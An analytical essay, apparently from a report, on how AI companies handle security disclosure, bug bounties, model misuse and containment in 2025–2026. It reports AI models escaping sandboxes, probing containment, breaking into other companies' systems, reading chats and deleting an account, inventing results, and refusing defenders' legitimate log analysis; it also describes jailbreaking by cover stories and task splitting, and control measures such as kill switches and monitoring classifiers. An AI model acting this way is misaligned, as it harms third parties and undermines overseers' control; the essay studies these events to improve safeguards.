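In 2025, Hall and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from security's history. They accept that hiding a system's design can make an attacker's work harder, but argue that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it and makes it harder for others to find and fix. They support reporting a flaw to the system's maker first, as long as publication follows.

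Their main example is anonymised data. Organisations used to publish records such as people's Netflix viewing histories after removing the names. Experts' doubts had little effect until researchers publicly re-identified people in the data. Organisations then became more careful, but the people who had been re-identified couldn't get their privacy back.

On misuse, Hall and colleagues compare AI to encrypted messaging and Tor, which criminals use but dissidents and journalists need. They acknowledge the parallel is limited.

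The two papers make different assumptions about how fast defenders can act. Shevlane and Dafoe assume that many victims of AI misuse will adapt slowly or not at all, because the weakness being exploited is a useful habit, such as trusting a familiar voice. Hall and colleagues assume that defenders with access to a system will improve it faster than attackers can exploit what they learn, at least over the decades in which security developed its norms. Suppose attackers need a week to use a publication. People are then exposed for two weeks if the fix is a patch that takes three weeks, but for almost five years if it is a change of habit that takes five years.

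Both papers can be right because they mostly address different things. Hall and colleagues have in mind systems that people can't avoid, such as software that influences bail decisions, where the owner can fix a fault and secrecy mainly protects the owner. Shevlane and Dafoe are concerned with knowledge that people could use against others. Publication seems the better default for systems like the bail software and a worse one for knowledge that could be misused.

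Capable AI models can now help unskilled people apply published methods, which increases the number of attackers who could use a method but not discover it themselves. These models can also help attackers rediscover what a laboratory has withheld, so secrecy delays them less than it did in 2020.

### An espionage report without the usual evidence

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

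When security companies report an attack, they usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces that other organisations can look for in their own records, such as the addresses of the intruders' servers or digital fingerprints of their malicious files. Anthropic published none with its report on an AI-powered hacking campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, said the report contained no "actionable intelligence" and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools could detect. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value", and another researcher called it "marketing guff" on social media, according to BleepingComputer.

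The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had withheld what defenders needed while giving capable hackers a blueprint. The second part of that complaint doesn't fit well with Beaumont's view that the techniques were already familiar. But if Beaumont is right, Anthropic had even less reason to be secretive about them.

Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. An organisation without such an agreement could still have used old server addresses to check whether it had been a victim. One reason to keep an intruder's addresses private is that publishing them tells the intruder which ones to abandon. But Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and banned the accounts as it found them,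 so by November the intruders presumably knew they had been discovered.

Jen Easterly, former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Prompts and code samples call for more caution than server addresses, since a working prompt could help the next attacker. Anthropic could have published Claude's failure rate without that risk. It said Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, but not how often.

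The claim about China is harder to judge. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the group and that no government had publicly confirmed the identification, though neither point disproves the claim. Klein mentioned overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and said he couldn't reveal everything. Security companies often keep such evidence secret, so Anthropic was following the security community's habits here.

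Anthropic has since published more. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes a study that matched the behaviour of 832 accounts, which Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, to known attack techniques. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators of compromise and names the malware of a suspected Russian group. It also contains snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Outsiders can compare part of the Russian case with a July report from Microsoft.

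The September report also says that every type of attacker Anthropic investigated now works the way the 2025 group did. This makes the earlier account more plausible, but the evidence still comes from Anthropic. The greater detail in 2026 suggests that the critics had asked for something Anthropic could safely provide.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of zero-day flaws, including some in every major operating system. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

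*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners and reports that Anthropic supplied $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling.

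Anthropic had stronger reasons for restricting its hacking model than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2 in 2019. Software makers can patch the flaws a hacking model finds, so a head start could help defenders. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. But the restriction had no obvious end date, because the model could keep finding flaws faster than people repaired them, as Anthropic's backlog of reported but unpatched open-source flaws later showed.

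A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, as OpenAI's critics said about GPT-2. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, urged security staff to "look past the marketing" to the burdens that AI tools would add to their work. That warning also had some commercial value, because Jowers was writing for Airbus Protect, a consultancy that sells security advice.

Restricted access also raises a fairness problem. Some of the world's richest companies could search their products for flaws with a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. In Anthropic's defence, when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everybody who uses their software benefits. But this doesn't help a hospital whose custom software has flaws that no partner will look for. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to give priority to more essential infrastructure providers,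 open-source maintainers and safety testers, in the US and overseas.

Governments wanted independent evidence of what Claude Mythos Preview could do, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains, and Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it "a step up" over earlier models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no model had done before.

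UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, though, found Mythos broadly level with other leading models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6, on isolated tasks. Its advantage was in long sequences of actions. The simulated network also had no security staff or monitoring, so Quinn stressed in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

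In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same network attack in six of ten attempts and a second attack in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first attack could be luck, but no model had completed the second before.

These results make it hard to dismiss the restriction as pure marketing. They also show how little time one company gains by withholding a model. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February AISI had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially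 exceeded even the faster rate.

*Behold Mythos!* describes how Anthropic later split its product into Claude Fable 5, a public model with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to selected partners. By September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the public and restricted versions were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic was no longer withholding the model itself, only access to it with fewer restrictions.

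In its September misuse report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging, but the finding covers only the misuse Anthropic detected, and the attackers it caught were doing a lot of damage with its less capable models.

### When a model refuses to help the defenders

The people Anthropic's safeguards blocked in July 2026 included defenders at Hugging Face. Commercial models refused to analyse their attack logs, so they had to use GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters.

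Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the full record of the attack, which took hours instead of the usual days. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the analysis didn't send any passwords from the logs outside the company.

Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the choice of model drew more attention than the attack. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the choice showed how the US and Chinese AI industries depend on each other.

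The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own unfiltered test agents, so no refusal by a public model could have affected them. The episode therefore shows how refusals hamper defenders, but not whether they stop ordinary criminals. Many people, however, took it as proof that refusals hamper defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face itself complained of an "asymmetry", since no usage policy bound the attacker, but said this was no argument against safeguards on commercial models.

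The espionage campaign is better evidence for the complaint. Claude helped the spies after they said they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A defender during an emergency has a huge log full of obviously malicious commands and no reason to disguise it. A filter that judges requests by their appearance can therefore block defenders while allowing attackers who disguise their requests.

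However, safeguards did hinder the spies, who had to invent a cover story and were eventually detected because the attack went on so long. Less skilled or less patient attackers may give up, leaving no incident to report. Hugging Face's staff, by contrast, could describe exactly how the filters had hampered them, so public debate probably overstates the harm of refusals compared with their benefit.

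A better filter would consider what the user wants done. Suppose 99 of every 100 people who submit an attack log are defenders. Refusing all 100 makes sense only if the one attacker would do more harm with the answer than the 99 defenders would prevent. That is unlikely when the request is to explain an attack that has already happened, because the attacker already knows what they did. It may well be the case when the request is to write a new attack. The two kinds of request aren't always easy to tell apart, since a log can contain working attack code and the user might next ask how to improve it.

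### Vetted access

Anthropic checks who is asking for access through its Cyber Verification Program, which is meant to give many more organisations the abilities of a Mythos model for specific defensive tasks. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models, but only after the break-in.

Vetting works best when it happens in advance. The attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and a company that applies for access on Saturday night can't wait until Monday for a review. Small organisations without security staff are the least likely to have applied beforehand, and they also need the most help.

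Checking an organisation doesn't guarantee that the right person is using its account. In its September report, Anthropic described criminals who stole a company's key for using AI models and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. If that key had belonged to a vetted defender, the thieves could have used a model with fewer safeguards. A good record isn't proof of good intentions either. One attacker in the same report claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had also extorted.

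These problems are reasons to limit what each vetted account can do. A hospital that uses a model to read attack logs doesn't need one that will write new attacks. The provider can tie the account to the hospital's own machines so that a stolen key won't work elsewhere. Providers could also run an emergency line, like the one in a penetration-test contract, for victims who never applied for an account.

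Even a good programme wouldn't fully replace open-weight models, because some victims can't send stolen passwords or patient records to another company during a break-in. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. Attackers can download the same model whether or not defenders do.

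## Outsiders who test the AI companies

When an AI company keeps its methods and evidence private, outsiders can check its claims only by testing its products. Some of that testing looks like an attack, and the company may thank the researchers, sue them or close their accounts. Security researchers spent decades getting software companies to state in writing how they would respond. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw and usually which systems they may test. A bug bounty pays them for reports under stated rules. Either can include a safe harbor, a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban researchers who follow the rules.

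### From lawsuits to bounties

Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its web browser in 1995, but for years few companies copied it, and some threatened researchers instead. In August 2008 three MIT students planned a talk at the DEF CON security conference about weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards. The transit authority sued them, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and a federal judge ordered them not to disclose the weaknesses, though the conference had already handed out their slides. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

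Threats like this didn't fix any flaws, and they led researchers to keep quiet or publish anonymously. Companies gradually found it more useful to hear from the researchers. Hall and colleagues list inviting scrutiny and accepting unsolicited reports among the practices the security community now relies on. By 2016 even the Pentagon was paying hackers to test its public websites.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* calls this a "hard-fought victory" after years of advocacy. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to make such systems, or the people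 who use them, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

The policy restrains only federal prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it. The computer's owner can still sue, and state or foreign prosecutors can still bring charges. The policy also covers only the search for security flaws, which leaves out much AI research, such as testing whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

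### What 264 AI companies invite people to report

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They merged product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, into a list of 264 companies. They then searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 documents. Some were only an email address with a few lines of text.

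The researchers divided the documents into standard parts, such as scope and safe harbor, and searched them for AI terms, which yielded 422 passages about AI. Two researchers independently classified 100 of the passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of the two classified the rest.

They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the 264 companies, or 36%. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws at all. Where a policy took a position on a particular kind of flaw, the results varied widely:

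| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are easy to misread because so few policies took a position. Of all 264 companies, fewer than 4% expressly accepted reports of prompt injection and about 1% accepted reports of jailbreaks. For hallucination, one company accepted reports and six excluded them, so the share is 14%, as the study's detailed results state. The study's introduction gives 17%, which may come from dividing one by six instead of seven. If one more company had taken a position and accepted hallucination reports, the share would have been 25%.

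A company whose policy never mentions AI might still pay a researcher who reports a prompt injection that leaks customers' data, because it would pay for any leak. Piao and colleagues put 115 companies in this group. Ten others ran private programmes whose rules only invited researchers could see.

The companies that build the models did better than average. Only 8% of them had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of those that didn't. The study covers changes up to August 2025, when companies were revising their rules quickly, so reporting channels and safe harbors are probably more common in late 2026.

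### Why companies exclude what models say

Eight companies said they excluded AI flaws because the reports showed no real effect on security, which was the most common reason. Seven said the model was behaving as expected. Others said that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, that the risk was low or that they couldn't patch it. Google's policy said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing all jailbreaks might be infeasible.

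A bounty needs a clear test of who has earned the money, so a company can reasonably decline to pay for some reports. If it paid for every bad answer, it would receive thousands of screenshots of rude replies. Google (2023) set a clear test for model theft. It would accept an attack that extracted the exact design or weights of a confidential model, but not one that only approximated them.

They are weaker reasons for not wanting to know. A user who gets a model's help in making a poison is also working in their own session, but the poison can harm someone else. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving AI companies and found that most concerned content, which the policies were least likely to cover. Journalists and users supply the incident reports, so the database probably misses data thefts that they never learn about. Even so, content harms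 enough people that companies should want to hear about it.

Several companies now handle the worst content problems separately. Axios's *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) describes an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work repeatedly and across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later round that paid up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. Anthropic's main bounty still excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but its rules give an email address for reporting them.

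OpenAI's *Safety bug bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or repeat what a search engine would find. OpenAI will consider other flaws if they directly harm users and it can take a specific step to fix them. The program would pay someone who found a way to make an agent leak a user's files, but probably not someone whose careful study showed that a chatbot slowly reinforces users' delusions, because no single step would fix that.

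### When rules against misuse also ban research

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users from getting around a model's safeguards. A researcher who wants to know whether the safeguards work has to try to get around them. An automatic filter receives similar prompts from the researcher and from a criminal, and the company can close either person's account without going to court. Losing an account halfway through a comparison of several models can end the researcher's project.

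Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers' accounts. Earlier that year, they and a larger group of co-authors had asked companies for two promises. The first was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. The second was a technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers' accounts. A company could provide this by letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or by offering a fair appeal to anyone it suspended.

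Outsiders argue that it matters who chooses the testers. A company's own staff and contractors look mainly for what the company asks them to find, and they may hesitate to embarrass it. OpenAI, for example, selects the members of its outside red-teaming network and commissions their work, and CyberScoop reports that some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Such testers find real problems, but the public usually hears about those problems only if the company agrees.

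In 2025 Longpre and a wider group, including security researchers, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It calls for standard reports of AI flaws and for disclosure programmes that cover more than security. It also proposes a coordination centre that would send one report to every company affected, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on ten companies' models would not have to find ten contacts.

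AI companies can object that anybody can claim to be a researcher. The spies who misused Claude in 2025 said they were doing defensive testing, and an account that keeps asking about biological weapons is alarming no matter who owns it. But a safe harbor doesn't require a company to answer such questions. The company can block the requests, suspend the account while it investigates, and restore access if the owner turns out to be doing research. Vetting researchers in advance would make this faster, but it favors people at universities, and many of the best bug-finders in security have never worked at one.

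Companies and bounty platforms have adopted part of the proposal. HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbor for AI research on 20 January, modelled on the one it introduced for ordinary security research in 2022. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to support researchers if somebody else does. HackerOne's *Safe harbor* explains that adopting it doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can adopt the safe harbor and still pay nothing for jailbreaks.

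HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith, but Anthropic reserves that decision for itself. In its bounty rules, it promises no legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow them. Its older disclosure policy had the same wording while carrying HackerOne's seal for security research, so a company can carry the seal without following the advice. Anthropic's promise covers only legal action and doesn't mention account closures, which were half of what the 2024 proposal was about.

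### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral tested Anthropic under its bug bounty, and the two companies are still arguing about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft of Cathedral's report that the Washington Post had reviewed. Cathedral said in the draft that its AI agents had needed less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. The agents got in through flaws in business software made by other companies.

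Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said they had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which may be why the two sides give different figures for how long the intrusion took.

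A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives more of both sides' arguments. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice for security research and kept its data access to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read the draft for the Post. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

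Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral gains customers if the break-in looks alarming, and one of its founders had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic had an incentive to play down its own lapse.

### Whether the suppliers' software was in scope

Logan Graham of Anthropic called the approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in third-party products, according to Wright's *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (2026).

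That would have been hard to dispute under Anthropic's older disclosure policy, which expressly excluded systems that a third party owned or ran, including its service providers' systems, even if they had an Anthropic web address. Anthropic closed the disclosure programme on 7 May 2026 and sent researchers to the bug bounty. The bounty's general rules, dated the same day, refer to testing "Anthropic's systems" and don't repeat the exclusion. They even mention a discretionary $100 reward when a third party fixes a flaw in coordination with Anthropic.

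Unless Anthropic changed those rules before October, a tester could have read them as permission to go through a supplier. That reading is generous to Cathedral, though, because paying for a report about a supplier's flaw is different from allowing someone to exploit it. Bounty programmes also usually list the systems that testers may attack, as penetration-test contracts do. The rules include an address for questions, and a careful tester would have used it before going through another company's product. Anthropic could have avoided much of the argument by keeping one sentence of its old policy.

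### Whether the suppliers agreed

Anthropic can consent to tests of its own systems but not of another company's. If Anthropic ran a supplier's program on its own machines, its permission might have been enough. If the program ran on the supplier's machines, as is common with business software, Cathedral also needed the supplier's permission, which the supplier may have given through its own bounty. The public accounts don't establish where the program ran or whether the supplier had given permission.

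One supplier may hold data for thousands of customers, so an agent that exploits a flaw to reach Anthropic's records could reach another customer's by mistake. Anthropic's safe harbor wouldn't protect the tester from a lawsuit by that customer or the supplier, because a company can't promise that others won't sue.

Cathedral can fairly answer that criminals don't respect these boundaries. If testers have to stop wherever a supplier's system begins, nobody tests the route an intruder would take. The same problem arises in ordinary penetration testing, where clients ask their suppliers for permission beforehand. A bug bounty is open to strangers, so the company that runs it would have to arrange that permission in its supply contracts.

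### Whether the testers went further than proof required

Anthropic's rules are much clearer about what testers may do once they are inside a system. Testers may exploit a flaw only as far as is reasonably needed to prove it exists. They must avoid opening data or communications, keep no copies, and report any data they accidentally see.

Cathedral's agents reached several kinds of sensitive material, but it isn't clear whether they went further than they needed to. One harmless record is usually enough to prove access. However, the agents could have reached a store of salaries without reading them, and a list of file names might have been enough for Cathedral's report. The suppliers' flaws may also have led to separate systems, each of which needed its own proof. Anthropic could probably use its logs to show which files the agents opened, but it hasn't published them.

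Bounty rules also encourage testers to go further. Anthropic requires a working proof and lets testers combine several flaws in one report when needed to show the impact. Other companies reject reports with "no measurable security impact", as the software maker Asana puts it. A tester who stops after finding a way in may therefore be told that it exposes nothing valuable. The sensible response is to stop there anyway, describe what seems reachable and ask the company to confirm it. AI agents make stopping harder, because one left running for hours can open many files before a person looks at what it has found.

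Anthropic's rules also require researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to the company. According to 凤凰网's sources, Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers. Read strictly, the rule would disqualify Cathedral, as well as any academic hoping to publish a paper or consultant hoping to win a client. Mixed motives are normal in this work, so it would be fairer to judge testers by how they behaved.

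### Claude's intrusions and Cathedral's

Anthropic's complaints about Cathedral can be compared with how it described the break-ins by its own models, which it had disclosed three months earlier. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company did not blame the models' behaviour for part of what happened until around the time it resumed testing.

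Cathedral acted better than Claude in several ways. Anthropic had at least invited outsiders to test some of its systems, while the companies Claude broke into had invited nobody. Cathedral reported its own break-in, whereas Claude's first victims learned of theirs only after about three months. Claude also read people's chats and deleted a user's account, which was more than it needed to do to prove a flaw. A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic judges outsiders who break into its systems more strictly than it judges its own products when they break into other people's.

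Anthropic's best answer is that Cathedral, unlike Anthropic, chose its target. People who deliberately enter a company's systems can read the rules first, and Anthropic accepts a similar limit on its own planned research. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says that its policy on flaws in closed-source software applies where Anthropic has "obtained appropriate authorization". Anthropic also published long accounts of its models' conduct, corrected them when they proved too favorable, and agreed to an outside investigation. Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment to the Post.

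That answer is mostly convincing about blame, since a deliberate intrusion calls for more care than an accident, but less convincing about harm, which is the same to a victim either way. Anthropic is right that a victim needs a complete record of what an intruder did. The companies Claude broke into needed one too, but Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed an entire incident.

The publication rules are less even-handed. Anthropic gives other makers deadlines, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened them three weeks after the dispute became public. But its May bounty rules set no deadline for letting outsiders reveal flaws in its own systems. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, which would be easier to believe if it set itself a deadline.

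OpenAI took a different view of Cathedral. On 2 November it announced that the startup would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences, and that OpenAI was "more than quadrupling" its bounty for critical findings. Wright couldn't tell whether this was a new increase or the one described in *Security on the path to AGI*, when OpenAI raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025.

Questions about Cathedral's conduct are much easier to settle if OpenAI hires it, because OpenAI can then list the systems to be tested, get its suppliers' permission and tell the testers when to stop. But OpenAI can also decide how much of the findings to make public, which Longpre and co-authors see as the weakness of relying on hired testers. A bounty could keep testers independent and still protect suppliers if its rules included two requirements. Anyone who reached a supplier's system would have to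 stop and report it, and the company would then have a fixed number of days to get the supplier's permission or run the test itself.

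## Which security norms AI companies adopted or resisted, and why

A company could easily write both of those requirements into its bounty rules, but keeping to them would be harder once a tester found something embarrassing in a supplier's system. Adoption of a norm is therefore worth checking in three ways. A company may have *stated* the norm in a public policy, *built* it into its systems so that engineers can't easily skip it, or *followed* it on an occasion when doing so took time, cost money or damaged its reputation.

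Companies sometimes act on a security norm before they publish rules for it. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July 2026, more than five weeks before it published rules for such tests. OpenAI had built a tool that raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff who responded let the evaluation continue. The best evidence that a company has adopted a norm is that it follows the norm even when this means giving something up, though outsiders mostly hear about such occasions from the company itself.

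### Ten norms at three companies

The table gives the main public evidence for each company. A dash means that evidence is missing, which doesn't imply that the company refused. OpenAI and Anthropic published a lot in 2026 because they had accidents to explain. The last column describes Google as a whole.

| Norm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Built: frontier training offline, October 2026 | Built: clusters block outgoing traffic by default, spring 2026; no live internet in internal evaluations, October 2026 | – |
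| Least privilege | Partly built: shared login withdrawn, July 2026 | Partly built: fewer accounts with permanent access, spring 2026 | – |
| Written scope | – | Stated: required in the prompt of every hacking test, August 2026 | – |
| Stopping on an alert | Not followed, June 2026; stated, August; followed, September; built, November | Followed, July 2026; built, August 2026 | – |
| Notifying victims | Followed, July 2026; over 100 organisations told by October | Followed, July 2026, after some delay | – |
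| Coordinated disclosure | Stated without a deadline, June 2025; followed, July 2026 | Stated; own deadline missed, mid-2026; shorter deadlines from January 2027 | Followed: 90-day deadline applied to 2,131 flaws by July 2025 |
| Bounties | Built: top reward raised to $100,000, 2025 | Built: jailbreak bounty, 2024; general rules, May 2026 | Built: some AI flaws included, 2023 |
| Safe harbor | Stated for security research, by 2024 | Stated, by 2024; the company alone judges good faith | Stated for security research, by 2024 |
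| Outside review | Followed: August and October 2026; auditor promised | METR review agreed, August 2026; auditor promised | Auditor promised |
| Consent for live tests | – | Sidestepped: live access suspended, October 2026 | – |

The older entries are mostly about outsiders who find flaws, or about flaws in other people's products. OpenAI (2025) listed penetration testing and its bug bounty among its safety measures before that year's Paris AI summit. Nearly all the entries about a company's own experiments date from 2026, most of them after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

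The consent row has the fewest entries. Anthropic dealt with the problem of live websites by taking its internal evaluations off the internet, so it no longer has to ask the websites' owners for consent. This protects outsiders better than a consent form would, but it doesn't settle what the company should do if it wants to resume testing on live websites.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI took emergency measures first. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes. It later removed Artifactory from the sandboxes. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack.

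OpenAI's August report describes a new research architecture, designed on the assumption that an intruder may already control any single program, service or machine. High-risk code must run in virtual machines. One network barrier surrounds the sandbox and an independent one surrounds the whole cluster, so breaching the first doesn't breach the second. OpenAI was also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Parts of the plan were unfinished in August, including a tool for halting evaluations across the company and a way to end a run automatically if nobody answered an alert.

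The next failure came within a month. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model escaped through a gap in the filtering of name lookups, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, gives the date as 2 September, which looks like a dropped zero.) The model had connected to another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

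OpenAI resumed training without live internet access. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), OpenAI thought this was the responsible course given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and infrastructure security. The training environment still connected to a few services for collecting measurements, keeping logs and checking identities. OpenAI had its own agents attack these services, and the agents found flaws in nearly all of them that gave a limited route to the internet. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also include escapes from hardened virtual machines and messages between supposedly isolated tasks.

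OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities it found and told its suppliers. That same week, METR and Redwood Research reported several more in OpenAI's internal systems, so "offline" doesn't necessarily mean "air-gapped". Finding vulnerabilities through attacks by its own agents is still an improvement on July, when OpenAI learned about the holes in its sandbox from an accident.

In November OpenAI described a better way to stop a model. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A central system handles other cases, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as covering every research job in which a model produces output. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also fails safe, so the models stop if it breaks down.

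The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the run. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff let the run continue. OpenAI's other targets matter more here. They allow half an hour to notify staff of suspicious activity, and another half hour for staff to rule out a false alarm or pause the run. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, a model could continue for about an hour.

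OpenAI has also adopted safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the framework for them was unfinished when training resumed three days later. By 18 November, safety cases were part of OpenAI's process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

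### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a classifier that watches for a model probing its sandbox or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it follows itself. By default, the sandbox has no outside connection except to the model, and testers check this before every evaluation. They first ask the model to break out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, and confirm that each exercise has a solution. The prompt must list targets, permitted actions and network limits, and must phrase the limits as instructions,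 not as facts about the test.

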